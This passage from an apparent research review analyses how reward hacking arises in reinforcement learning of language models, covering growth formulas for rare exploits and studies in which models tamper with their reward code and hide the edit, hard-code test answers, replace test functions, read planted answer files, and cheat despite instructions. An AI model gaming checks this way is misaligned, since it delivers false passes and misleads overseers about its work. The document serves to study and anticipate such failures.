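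Training can also widen what a model tries, even if the reward carries no information. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) reports results on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. In one version of the test, with 64 attempts per task, the model succeeded on 56 percent of tasks before training and 87 percent after training with random rewards. This is the reverse of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found. In ALFWorld, the model acts over many turns, as coding agents do.

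The evidence supports a looser limit than the one Yue and colleagues proposed. Training with an all-or-nothing reward mostly amplifies complete behaviours that the starting policy already produces sometimes, but it can also combine parts into new behaviours. Exploit B is such a combination. Finding a file, editing it and running a command are all routine for a coding model, so the parts are common even if the combination is rare.

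### Stepping stones

Suppose exploit C consists of four steps, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000 once the previous step is done. The chance of completing all four is the original 1 in a trillion, and it stays there if the early steps earn no reward. But if the first three steps do earn some reward, and training makes each of them occur half the time, the chance of the whole chain rises to 1 in 8,000. A further 12,800 rollouts would then find it with a probability of about 80 percent.

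Whether a policy can reach a distant exploit can therefore depend on rewards for behaviour that is not an exploit. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, studied this kind of dependence using honest solutions instead of exploits. They adapted a puzzle game, Manufactoria, into a programming language that no model could have seen, and chose a family of puzzles in which the program must recognize a given pattern of colours. Their starting model, with 4 billion parameters, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. That would be 12,800 failures over the 100 test puzzles, which is still compatible with a success rate of 1 in 100,000.

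Reinforcement learning with a reward only for passing every test case made no progress. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test cases passed. This produced some early learning, but progress levelled off after about 100 steps with almost no complete solutions. They succeeded by using partial credit as a warm-up and then switching back to the all-or-nothing reward. The model solved fewer than 1 percent of puzzles for about 450 steps, or about 346,000 rollouts at 768 per step, before its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100 percent. Someone watching only the success rate would have had little warning of the rise.

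Intermediate training steps have to lead toward the target task. Training first on an easier family of pattern-matching puzzles prepared the model for the target puzzles, but training first on a number-comparison family of similar difficulty did not. On a harder family, the model scored zero even after the warm-up with partial credit.

Clay and colleagues found a comparable effect on a single competition mathematics problem. An all-or-nothing reward raised a model's success rate from 3.92 to 10.2 percent, and a reward for each correct reasoning step raised it to 92.2 percent. They designed the step rewards for this one problem, so the result shows how much good partial credit can help but is little evidence of how often designers will have it.

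Partial credit can lead to exploits by the same mechanism. If the date task gave a tenth of a point for each visible test passed, a policy would gain some reward by hard-coding one answer and more by hard-coding a second. A real example is the intermediate reward used in NetHack, a dungeon game that researchers use as a training environment. Dharna and colleagues explain that winning is too rare to provide a learning signal, so researchers usually reward the game score. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring systems stayed in the early levels and killed monsters for points.

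Dharna and colleagues also describe an exploit that emerged only after a series of ordinary strategies. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders learned to block the entrances to their rooms with boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls using ramps. Later the seekers learned to climb onto a box beside a locked ramp and "surf" it across the floor to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let them push themselves along without touching the ground. The simulator had this flaw from the start. Surfing became worth learning after the hiders had learned to build shelters, and the seekers' practice with ramps gave them a way onto the box.

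*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) is the best-known test of whether learning milder exploits can lead a model to deliberate tampering. Denison and colleagues trained a language model on a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious kinds of gaming, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then tested it in a new environment, where it could edit the code that computed its own reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in 7 of those it also changed the tests in a way that hid the edit. A model not trained on the series did not tamper in any of 100,000 attempts.

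A rate of 45 in 32,768 is about 1 in 730, so tampering would appear about 18 times in a training run of 12,800 rollouts. Learning the milder kinds of gaming had made tampering likely enough to be sampled, even though tampering itself was never rewarded. Training the model to stop the milder gaming lowered the rate of tampering but did not bring it to zero. However, Denison and colleagues designed the environments to form a ladder, and an ordinary collection of training tasks may contain no such sequence. The later puzzle experiments give some reason to think the sequence matters, because two families of similar difficulty had sharply different effects.

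### One bug, three runs

These probabilities describe what one run might do, and two runs of the same recipe can end differently. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy to train networks to play Atari games. This method randomly changes a network's weights, scores each variant, and averages the best to form the next network. The Atari games included Q*bert, released in the 1980s, in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms.

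Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three networks on Q*bert with the same settings and about 800 variants per round, then played each finished network 30 times. The average scores were 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137. The network with the highest average exploited a bug. After completing the first level, it jumped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers did not know, the game failed to move on to the next level, the platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million.

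The averages imply that the other two runs missed the bug, though the paper doesn't state this directly. A single score near a million in 30 games would have added more than 30,000 to a network's average, and both of these networks averaged less than 17,000. The network that found the bug could not use it reliably, and scored low in 22 of its 30 games.

Three runs are too few to estimate the chance of finding the bug with any precision. If that chance were one in three per run, a team that trained three networks would have about a 30 percent chance of missing the bug in all three, and could then truthfully report that its method had never found an exploit in Q*bert.

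## When a sampled exploit is reinforced

A policy can sample a rewarded behaviour and still barely learn it. This happened with one of Clay and colleagues' models, which was rewarded for a film quotation that it produced 0.31 percent of the time. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a different model that started at the same rate with the target word "copper" and used it in half its responses after 45 training steps. Both models probably sampled the rewarded behaviour many times, so the difference must come largely from how training reinforced those samples.

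### Growth from a small starting probability

A policy with only two outcomes is simple enough to solve exactly. The derivation below is our own, not a published result, and it makes four assumptions:

- Each rollout is an exploit with probability p or an honest attempt with probability 1 − p. Training adjusts a single number, the log-odds θ = ln(p/(1 − p)).
- The exploit earns Δ more reward on average than an honest attempt, and Δ is positive and constant.
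- Every step applies the average update, as if the batch were infinitely large.
- Nothing else changes p. In particular, there is no penalty for leaving a reference policy, and the model does not reason about the grader and search for exploits deliberately.

Expected reward rises with θ at the rate Δp(1 − p). The plain policy gradient changes θ in proportion to that slope, so with learning rate η,

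dθ/dt = ηΔp(1 − p).

A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so dp/dt = ηΔp²(1 − p)², or about ηΔp² while p is small. Growth is slow at first because a rare exploit contributes little to the average update and a given update barely changes a small probability. From a starting probability p₀, the exploit takes about 1/(ηΔp₀) steps to reach half of all rollouts, so an exploit that starts ten times rarer takes about ten times as long.

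Many training methods also divide each rollout's distance from its group's average by the spread (the standard deviation) of the group's scores. The best known is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which DeepSeek used for R1. Suppose the exploit always scores 1 and honest attempts always score 0, as on a task too hard for the model. In a very large group the spread is √(p(1 − p)), and dividing by it gives

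dθ/dt = η√(p(1 − p)).

The time to reach one half is now about 2/(η√p₀), so an exploit a hundred times rarer takes only ten times as long.

The *natural gradient* sizes each step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, not its weights. Here that means dividing the plain update by p(1 − p), which leaves dθ/dt = ηΔ. The log-odds climb at a constant rate, and the exploit's probability reaches one half after about ln(1/p₀)/(ηΔ) steps.

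The table gives exact solutions for the three exploits in the date task, with η and Δ both set to 1 and honest attempts scoring 0. The learning rate means something different in each method, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Starting probability | Plain gradient | Divided by spread, large groups | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 (exploit A) | 57 | 14 | 3.9 |
| 1 in 100,000 (exploit B) | 100,000 | 630 | 11.5 |
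| 1 in a trillion (exploit C) | 1 trillion | 2 million | 27.6 |

B takes about 1,800 times as long as A under the plain gradient, 46 times as long with division by the spread, and three times as long under the natural gradient. So the update rule can greatly change the onset, even with the same environment and starting policy.

Reinforcement can make an already common exploit dominant almost immediately. In an experiment from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), an automatic checker accepted 69.5 percent of a model's answers before reinforcement learning, but only 30.5 percent were correct. After GRPO training on 320 responses, the checker accepted 99.4 percent, but only 2.2 percent were correct. The results moved in the same direction in all five repeats.

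### One success at a time

The square-root law needs groups large enough to contain several exploits each. For a rare exploit, a typical group contains none and an unusual one contains a single success. If one rollout in a group of G scores 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 1/G and the spread is √(G − 1)/G. The success lies (G − 1)/G above the average, and dividing by the spread gives it an *advantage*, the weight it carries in the update, of

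√(G − 1).

If the exploit is the only rollout that passes, its advantage is 2.6 in a group of 8, 3.9 in a group of 16 and 7.9 in a group of 64. On an easy task, its advantage is much smaller. If seven of eight rollouts pass, six honestly and one by the exploit, each of the seven gets an advantage of 1/√7, or about 0.38.

When p is far below 1/G, the average push on θ is about p√(G − 1), so the time to dominance follows the 1/p law again but is shorter by a factor of about √(G − 1). The square-root law also fails if only some honest attempts pass, because their scores keep the spread large however rare the exploit is.

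Dividing by the spread does not always speed up exploits. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that GRPO exploited flawed rewards more slowly than RLOO, which compares rollouts without dividing by the spread. The paper suggests that the division dilutes extreme rewards. The √(G − 1) result applies to a single success among failures, which is how a rare exploit first appears on a hard task.

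The batch also has to contain the exploit. With N rollouts per step, the first success takes about 1/(pN) steps on average. At 256 rollouts per step, that is about 390 steps for exploit B and 3.9 billion for exploit C. The logarithmic law doesn't shorten this wait, because no update rule can reinforce a success that isn't in the batch.

More waits follow the first success. If each success multiplies p by m, each wait is 1/m as long as the one before, and all the waits, including the first, together take m/(m − 1) times as long as the first. The total is twice the first wait if each success doubles p, and 101 times the first wait if each success raises p by 1 percent. In either case, the total is proportional to 1/(pN), where p is its initial value. When there is less than about one exploit per batch, waiting therefore takes up most of the time to dominance.

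A third behaviour, in which the policy first moves toward the second-best action, can delay an exploit much longer than these formulas suggest. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions and exact updates. When the best action started at 5 percent, the second best at 1 percent and the worst at 94 percent, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. When the best started at 1 percent and the second best at 5 percent, the policy moved toward the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to leave it. If the best-scoring action is an exploit and the second best is a mediocre honest solution, the policy can stay near the honest solution for most of a run.

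In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) try to remove such delays by weighting each part of the update by its advantage and by how improbable the action was. They prove that, for simple choices among a fixed set of actions, this weighting makes the time to escape a poor action grow only with the logarithm of the starting probability ratio. The proof applies whether the rare action is a correct answer or an exploit, so the method should speed up the learning of both.

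### Prime Intellect's planted words

Prime Intellect, a company that hosts model training, planted an exploit to test the effect of starting probability. It trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, to write a story about an ancient forest and gave extra reward for a word that the prompt never mentioned. Each run rewarded a different word and lasted 100 steps with a batch size of 128.

| Rewarded word | Share of responses before training | Steps until half of responses contained it |
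|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7 percent at step 100 and was still rising. Prime Intellect concluded that there is "no rarity floor", meaning that a low starting rate slows an exploit but does not stop it.

Rarer words took longer. "Copper" was 25 times rarer than "forgotten" and took about four times as long, which is closer to the square-root law (five times) than to the 1/p law (25 times). The square-root law requires that little except the word affect the score, and the forest prompt met this condition because it had none of the writing checks used in the other experiments. However, one figure per word is not enough to establish a law.

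The claim about rarity goes well beyond the data. A rate of 0.16 percent is one response in 625, which is common compared with exploit B. All six starting rates match counts out of 640 responses. If that was the sample size, "Tuesday" appeared exactly once, which is compatible with any true rate from about 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 115. At the measured rate, a batch of 128 responses would contain the word about once every five steps, so the wait for its first appearance was short.

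The experiment could not have detected a floor at the level of exploit B, because B has only a 12 percent chance of appearing in a run's 12,800 responses. Prime Intellect lists variation in the hidden reward within a batch as a condition for hacking, and almost no batch would meet that condition for B.

A single word is also an unusually easy exploit. It can go almost anywhere in a story, and it is rewarded whatever the rest of the response contains. An exploit that takes several steps is rewarded only if the policy completes all of them in the same rollout. Prime Intellect did not test a multi-step exploit. The forest prompt also gave the policy almost no honest task that could compete with using the planted word.

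### Competition from the honest task

In its other experiments, Prime Intellect made the planted word compete with an honest task. The prompt asked for a short text with explicit requirements, such as exactly five sentences and no commas. The total reward was a weighted average of a visible score for meeting those requirements and a hidden score for containing the word "silver". Prime Intellect varied how many requirements counted and how they combined.

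| Visible task | Visible score during training | Steps until half of responses contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Pass only the easiest check | 1 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one check | 1 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The word "silver" spread fastest when the honest task was too hard for the model, and also quickly when the model had already mastered the task. In both cases the visible score hardly differed between responses, so "silver" was the main reason one response scored above another. The word spread more slowly on moderately difficult tasks because honest improvements also earned reward.

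As a safeguard, Prime Intellect required that no word contain the letter "v", which any response containing "silver" would violate. This backfired because the requirement also ruled out many ordinary words and so limited the visible score. Once that score stopped improving, the model started using "silver" anyway.

In the two-outcome derivation, the plain update to θ should be largest at p = 0.5, because a reward that is either on or off varies most when it is on half the time. The runs also support this. In every run that hacked, the variation in the hidden reward peaked within two steps of the takeoff of "silver", when the word was in 34 to 58 percent of responses.

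Whether an easy honest task encourages an exploit depends on how the rewards combine. "Silver" added reward even to a response that already met every requirement. The date task gives a reward of 1 for any pass, so once the policy solves it honestly every time, every rollout scores 1 and an exploit adds nothing. Experiments with pass-or-fail judges fit this explanation.

### Rarer exploits and a measured threshold

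When no rule can check an answer, some training runs use a second language model as a judge. These judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which of 14 such tricks a policy would exploit first. Their measure, *exposure*, is the expected number of times a trick is rewarded per training step. It equals the responses per step, times the probability that the starting policy produces the trick, times the share of problems on which the judge accepts it.

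These tricks were far rarer than Prime Intellect's words. The untouched 1.5-billion-parameter policy produced any of the 14 tricks in 19 of 174,760 responses, about 1 in 9,200. Even if a judge had accepted all 14 tricks, their combined exposure would have been below 0.03 per step. Three control runs of 300 steps, with 256 responses per step, showed no exploitation.

Lyu and colleagues then raised the tricks' starting probabilities by fine-tuning the policy on its own correct answers, with some of them replaced by the tricks. They counted a trick as having taken hold once its rate rose by 5 percentage points and stayed up for two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs, which covered seven judges and included the controls. In all 12, the first trick to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. It was the trick the judge accepted most often in only six of those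 runs, and the trick the policy produced most often in only two.

In the main runs, no exploit with an exposure below 1.92 rewards per step took hold. This may reflect the length of the runs rather than a minimum exposure needed for reinforcement. The exploits that took hold had first collected between 234 and 804 rewards. At 1.92 per step, an exploit would collect 576 in a 300-step run, so the runs may have ended before rarer exploits collected enough. Onset time was almost exactly proportional to 1/exposure, which is the 1/(pN) law with only accepted exploits counted.

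"Tuesday" began with an exposure of only about 0.2 and still reached nearly half of responses in 100 steps. Prime Intellect used a learning rate 100 times higher, so each success could have moved the policy much further, although learning rates in different set-ups are not strictly comparable. Any practical floor therefore depends on the training recipe and the run length. If exploit B had to be rewarded a few hundred times to take hold, it would need tens of thousands of steps at 256 rollouts each, but if two or three rewards were enough, it could take hold soon after it first appeared.

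Exploitation also depended on problem difficulty. All 12 cases occurred on a hard set of problems, which the policy solved 16.6 percent of the time before fine-tuning. On an easy set, which it solved 76.1 percent of the time, even tricks with exposures up to 9.4 stayed flat. Lyu and colleagues calculate that an accepted trick received about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems, where it was often the only success in its group.

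In some runs, a second exploit replaced the first, even though the second's starting exposure was as low as 0.89. Once the first exploit made up most of each group, its acceptance rate became the average that other responses had to beat. An exploit that the judge accepted more reliably could beat that average, if the policy still sampled it. An audit of the starting policy that listed only the likely first exploit would miss the exploits that replaced it.

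A judge's overall accuracy also did not predict its vulnerability. Policies exploited a judge with 97.9 percent accuracy in all three runs on hard problems. They exploited a related judge with 93.3 percent accuracy in only one of three runs, because it accepted the relevant tricks less often.

### Why the starting rate doesn't fix the onset

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) varied the training recipe on a much larger scale, recording 325 reinforcement learning runs with 33 recipes and more than 19.3 million rollouts. The policies were the 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameter versions of Qwen3, and the tasks were medium and hard programming problems.

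The two exploits that Deng and colleagues study resemble B and A in the date task. In one environment, the prompt says that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution but doesn't show the function, so the model can write its own version and pass. In the other, the model can hard-code the answers to the example tests in the prompt. Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of rollouts hack.

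The initial hack rate did not determine the onset. Some policies that hacked more before training took substantially longer to reach onset than policies that hacked less. Onset times for the same starting policy also differed greatly between recipes, and they varied between repeated runs of one recipe. Onset came earlier with more rollouts per problem. It also came earlier when easy problems were put first than under many of the alternative orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that an easy-first order leaves the hard problems for the end, where correct solutions are rare and compete only weakly with hacks, much as in the experiments with judges.

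They built a simulator, SimHack, to predict onset before a run begins. It works as follows:

1. Estimate from rollouts of the starting policy how often each problem leads to a correct solution, a hack or anything else.
2. Choose problems in the order the recipe specifies and draw simulated rollouts from those probabilities.
3. Score each rollout relative to others on the same problem, then adjust the probabilities on that problem and on all the others. The sizes of the adjustments come from a few real reference runs.
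4. Continue for the length of the planned run, and repeat the whole simulation to get a distribution of onsets.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the small model and tested it on eight recipes for the large one. Its predictions of a recipe's median onset were off by 11.3 percent on average, compared with 23.5 percent for estimates from five real runs of the same recipe. For one recipe both errors were exactly zero, probably because no run reached onset and the researchers recorded all of them at the final step. Without that recipe, the averages would be about 12.9 and 26.9 percent.

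The simulator also helped choose the order of problems. In real training, onset came 96.6 percent later on average with four hand-designed orders that the simulator rated low-risk than with four standard orders. The share of correct, honest solutions before onset was 4.7 percent higher in relative terms. The exploit remained in the environment in all these runs.

All this requires the researchers to know the exploit already. SimHack tracks hacks that a detector can recognize, so it can predict when a known exploit is likely to take over, but it can't discover exploit C. Its estimates for the run_tests() environment came from about a million rollouts before training (1,024 on each of 992 problems). If a behaviour never appears on a problem, the simulator assigns it a small positive probability chosen in advance.

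Prime Intellect and Deng and colleagues compared different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about the value of the initial rate. Prime Intellect's rarity experiment kept the model and settings fixed and changed the word, so the starting rate was the main difference between runs. Deng and colleagues compared policies and recipes that also differed in how much each success changed later behaviour. The two results are compatible if onset takes about K/(pN) steps, where K is the number of successes needed, p is the initial rate and N is the number of rollouts per step. Suppose one policy hacks in 0.2 percent of rollouts and needs 300 successes, while another hacks in 0.1 percent and needs 100. With the same number of rollouts per step, the second reaches onset first despite its lower initial rate.

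An auditor can therefore reasonably rank exploits within one planned run by their starting rates, if the auditor also accounts for how reliably each exploit earns reward. But comparing starting rates is a poor way to decide which of two recipes is safer.

### Exploits entangled with good work

The number of successes needed also depends on what usually accompanies the exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied judges that score open-ended answers against a written list of criteria. They added a known bias to the reward, such as a bonus for particular words or for answers that praise themselves, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO. The model exploited the bias in six of eight settings, with onset between steps 68 and 478. They define onset using both the gap between the biased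 and clean scores and how common the shortcut is among high-scoring answers.

For each of the six, the researchers measured an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. This is the odds that an answer shows the favored feature when it does the real task well, divided by the odds when it does not. The feature tends to accompany good answers when the ratio is above 1 and bad answers when it is below 1. On an instruction-following dataset, the odds ratios were 0.53, 0.86 and 1.09, and hacking began at steps 478, 301 and 116, respectively. On a healthcare dataset, the ratios were 0.57, 0.91 and 1.02, and hacking began at steps 460, 91 and 68.

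In the two-outcome derivation, this entanglement is part of Δ. The bonus in these experiments was 0.5. If answers with the favored feature score 0.1 higher than others on the real task, Δ is 0.6. If they score 0.2 lower, Δ is only 0.3, and under the plain gradient the exploit takes twice as long to spread. (The two score differences are invented.)

Six onsets is a small sample, and the favored features probably differed in how often they first appeared as well as in their odds ratios. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of hacking in two settings to rarity and think longer training might have led to it.

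### Exploits that training never samples

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that a system trained by reinforcement learning will not, in general, come to value reward for its own sake. One step of the argument applies to exploits, because in the methods Turner considers, reward strengthens whatever produced the behaviour that earned it, so the reward available for behaviour that never happened has no effect. Some theorems guarantee that learning will find the policy with the highest reward, but Turner points out that their conditions fail in practice, because real systems do not try every action and would soon destroy themselves if they did.

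For a single update, this follows from the arithmetic. If exploit C gave a million points instead of one, training would be unchanged until the first update that included it, and that update would be very different. Turner also considers a system that presses its own reward button by chance early in training, and accepts that the reward would make it press the button again. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the system can understand what pressing it would do. Here, that means fixing the exploits the policy can reach early.

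The same argument applies to honest behaviour that training never samples. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts small grid puzzles for language models. Each puzzle has a visible reward, and some also have a hidden safety score. In one based on a boat race, GPT-5-mini, with no training on the task, stepped back and forth between two squares to collect reward instead of going round the track. Smaller models trained on the visible reward settled into locally high-reward strategies before they had found the safer ones. Neither prompts that encouraged exploration nor a bonus for varied behaviour solved this.

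A language model uses the same weights for every task, so reinforcing an exploit on one task can raise the probability of exploits on others. Turner's argument therefore doesn't establish that an unsampled exploit will stay improbable. He notes that starting from a pretrained language model changes the situation in ways he had not yet analysed.

SimHack models this effect with a term in its update that lets a hack on one problem raise the hack rate on another. Deng and colleagues used that term to identify problems likely to start the spread. One of the highest-ranked rollouts returned memorized answers for three particular inputs and 0 for everything else. Clear hard-coding like this was much rarer at the start than ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the example tests, yet it came to dominate training. One possible reason is that the model can use hard-coding on almost any problem,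 whereas a particular wrong program helps on only one.

Reward hacking can also spread between less similar tasks. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to exploit rewards for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, raised its rate of gaming code tests from 4.2 to 28.3 percent. Training on code gaming raised sycophancy from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, although nothing in that training rewarded sycophancy. Khalifa and colleagues found that models that had learned to cheat on their number puzzle also cheated on ordinary programming problems, though less often on LeetCode than on the easier HumanEval set. In Denison and colleagues' series of environments, models also became more likely to tamper with the reward code before training had ever rewarded tampering.

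Transfer from other tasks can make an exploit more likely before the policy has ever used it. Suppose reinforcement on those tasks adds a constant 0.1 per step to the log-odds of exploit B (an invented figure). At 256 rollouts per step, the expected total number of uses of B would reach one after about 37 steps instead of 390, and B's own successes could then start to reinforce it. Even without that reinforcement, B would go from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 in about 69 steps. Turner would still be right that B's reward had no effect before B first appeared, but an engineer who left B unrepaired because it was rare in the starting policy would have misjudged the risk.

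How far this extends to exploit C is unknown. Sycophancy and code gaming were already fairly common before the training that increased them, and a policy doesn't have to discover how to hard-code answers or overwrite a test. Learning to overwrite tests might lead a policy to inspect the sandbox more often, but it would not teach the policy the particular chain of steps that C requires.

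## Exploits a model could use but does not: knowledge and inclination

Replacing the checking function in the date task takes one edit to one file, which any competent coding model can make, so difficulty can't explain why Exploit B's invented rate is only 1 in 100,000. The rate is low because the policy usually doesn't think of replacing the function, and when it does, it usually decides against it.

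An exploit's probability in a single rollout has three factors:

- *Knowledge* (k) is the chance that the policy has the exploit in mind, because it learned about it earlier, read about it in the prompt, or went looking and found it.
- *Inclination* (i) is the chance that a policy with the exploit in mind tries it.
- *Capability* (c) is the chance that an attempt succeeds.

The probability that a policy successfully uses an exploit is the product of knowledge, inclination and capability, p = k × i × c. The factors don't have to be independent, because inclination is measured only over rollouts in which the policy has the exploit in mind, and capability only over attempts. The formula leaves out exploits that a policy uses by accident, such as a wrong program that happens to pass the visible tests.

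The table splits the rates of exploits B and C in this way, again with invented numbers.

| Situation | Knowledge | Inclination | Capability | Probability per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B at the start | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| B, once the prompt mentions it | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| B, once the policy also thinks it acceptable | 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| C at the start | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in a trillion |
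| C, once the prompt lists the steps | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

In the last row, someone has found the flaw and written it down. The policy is no more skilled, but a run of 12,800 rollouts now has a 72 percent chance of sampling C, up from 1 in 78 million.

Several experiments show that a new prompt or new weights can bring an exploit within reach without making the policy more capable.

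### Documents that describe exploits

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave models knowledge of exploits before reinforcement learning, either by describing the exploits in the prompt or by training the models on documents about them. The reinforcement learning used coding tasks on which the exploits worked, and the models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests.

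In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models and environments, because Anthropic's are private. They used two sizes of Olmo 3, whose developers publish every stage of its training, and two of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family. The tasks were hard programming problems with three working exploits, each of which made the test software falsely report a pass.

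For the document version, the researchers generated about 70,000 texts describing the exploits, in the style of news articles, blog posts and research papers. After training on them, the models mentioned the specific exploits in 25 to 30 percent of answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0 to 7 percent for the original models. Training greatly increased the models' knowledge of the exploits, but their inclination to use them stayed low. When the prompt gave no hint of the exploits, the trained models hardly ever used them, and the original models never did.

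A low inclination was enough for some of the models to learn the exploits. When the prompt didn't mention the exploits, each Olmo model learned to exploit the tasks in both of its reinforcement learning runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Golechha and colleagues also accidentally ran a combination in which the prompt also described the exploits, and all four models learned to use them even though the prompt told them not to.

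These results don't completely isolate the effect of knowledge. The researchers switched the exploits off in the control runs, so those runs can't show how long an uninformed model would have taken to find them. For the document runs, they also enlarged the groups of rollouts and changed a setting to encourage exploration. The Olmo models had also received much less training in how to behave as assistants than the GPT-OSS models, which OpenAI had already finished training.

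Another comparison varied the model's inclination to hack and kept its knowledge of the exploits fixed. The researchers described the exploits to Olmo 7B and added one of six endings to the prompt, ranging from a request to hack to an instruction not to. The model learned to hack in all six runs, and learned fastest with the endings that encouraged hacking. The instruction not to hack slowed this learning but didn't prevent it.

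### Examples of cheating

A worked example of an exploit shows a model what the exploit is and also trains the model to use it. In the number-puzzle experiments of Khalifa and colleagues, the 1.2 percent of solutions that were cheats came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes tampered with the files when it couldn't solve a puzzle. The researchers followed the common practice of keeping every solution that passed the test, which included the cheats.

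They later removed the cheating solutions and repeated the same reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its hacking rate stayed near zero throughout, and it solved about 78 percent of puzzles honestly. With the cheating solutions included, it had ended up cheating in over 96 percent of its answers. About 190 cheating examples caused this difference, although the model could presumably have written "return True" without seeing any of them.

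Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheating examples in sets of 2,000. In all three small models they tested, hacking began earlier with 10 or 20 percent than with 5 percent. The share seems to matter more than the count. Llama-3.2-3B hacked in under 20 percent of rollouts after seeing about 190 cheats among 15,600 examples, but in about 80 percent after seeing 100 among 2,000. (The total amount of training differed as well.)

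An example of one exploit can also make a model more willing to use others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The easiest requires only a particular string in a comment, while one of the harder ones involves altering the data the checker uses to compute its expected answers. Each type has its own flawed checker, and a separate secure checker tests whether the program really works. The problem descriptions contain disguised clues, such as logs and error messages, that could in principle let a model work out the exploit.

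EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, first tried plain reinforcement learning on the 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. The group then fine-tuned four models on 371 examples covering 13 of the 26 exploit types and tested them on the other 13.

| Model after fine-tuning | Exploits found when asked to look | Exploits used when not asked |
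|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | About 35% | About 25% |
| Qwen 3 32B | About 35% | Under 5% |

The two models were about equally good at finding and carrying out exploits on request. Without the request, GPT-OSS's exploit rate fell to about 70 percent of its rate with the request, and Qwen's fell to less than 15 percent. The gap reflects both knowledge and inclination, because asking a model to look for exploits makes it search and also implies permission to use what it finds. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen's slow-changing inclination also explains why it learned to hack slowly under reinforcement learning.

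These figures describe models already fine-tuned on other exploits, so they shouldn't be used as estimates for the same models before fine-tuning. The fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked, but there were exceptions, including one type that both models in the table managed only after fine-tuning.

In one study, GPT-OSS 20B failed to learn hacking after reading documents about it. In another, it used new exploits without being asked after training on examples. One possible reason is that documents give a model only knowledge of hacking, while examples also make it inclined to hack, but the two studies differed in many other ways.

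### Knowing how and having permission

A prompt can change what a model knows without changing its weights. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) put text games inside a simulated file system and planted exploits there, so that software could record every use with certainty. One exploit was a file containing the answer to the word-guessing game Wordle. In the easiest version, the prompt told the model where the file was. In the next easiest, the file was in the model's home folder, where a single command would have revealed it.

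The models Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 read the answer in every attempt when told where it was, but never in any of the five harder versions. Each result comes from 30 attempts, so the true rate in the harder versions could still be several percent. Both models were able to list the contents of a folder. But telling a model where the answer is may look like permission to read it, and the rules didn't forbid opening other files. The result doesn't show whether the models failed to think of looking or thought they shouldn't.

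*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a preprint from Harvard Business School, separates knowing about an exploit from being permitted to use it. Vaid gave AI agents (language models working with tools) programming problems with one wrong test, so that every correct program would fail. Vaid told the agents not to bypass tests or write special cases for them, and to report any task they couldn't complete. In most experiments the model was GPT-5.6 Luna, with fixed weights.

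When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. When they could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions, 94 percent cheated if the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, and 4 percent cheated if it contained only honest work. Vaid then varied parts of what the agents saw.

| Change to what the agent saw | Cheating before the change | Cheating after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 4 of 68 | 30 of 68 |
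| A working cheat, with no author or verdict | 4 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
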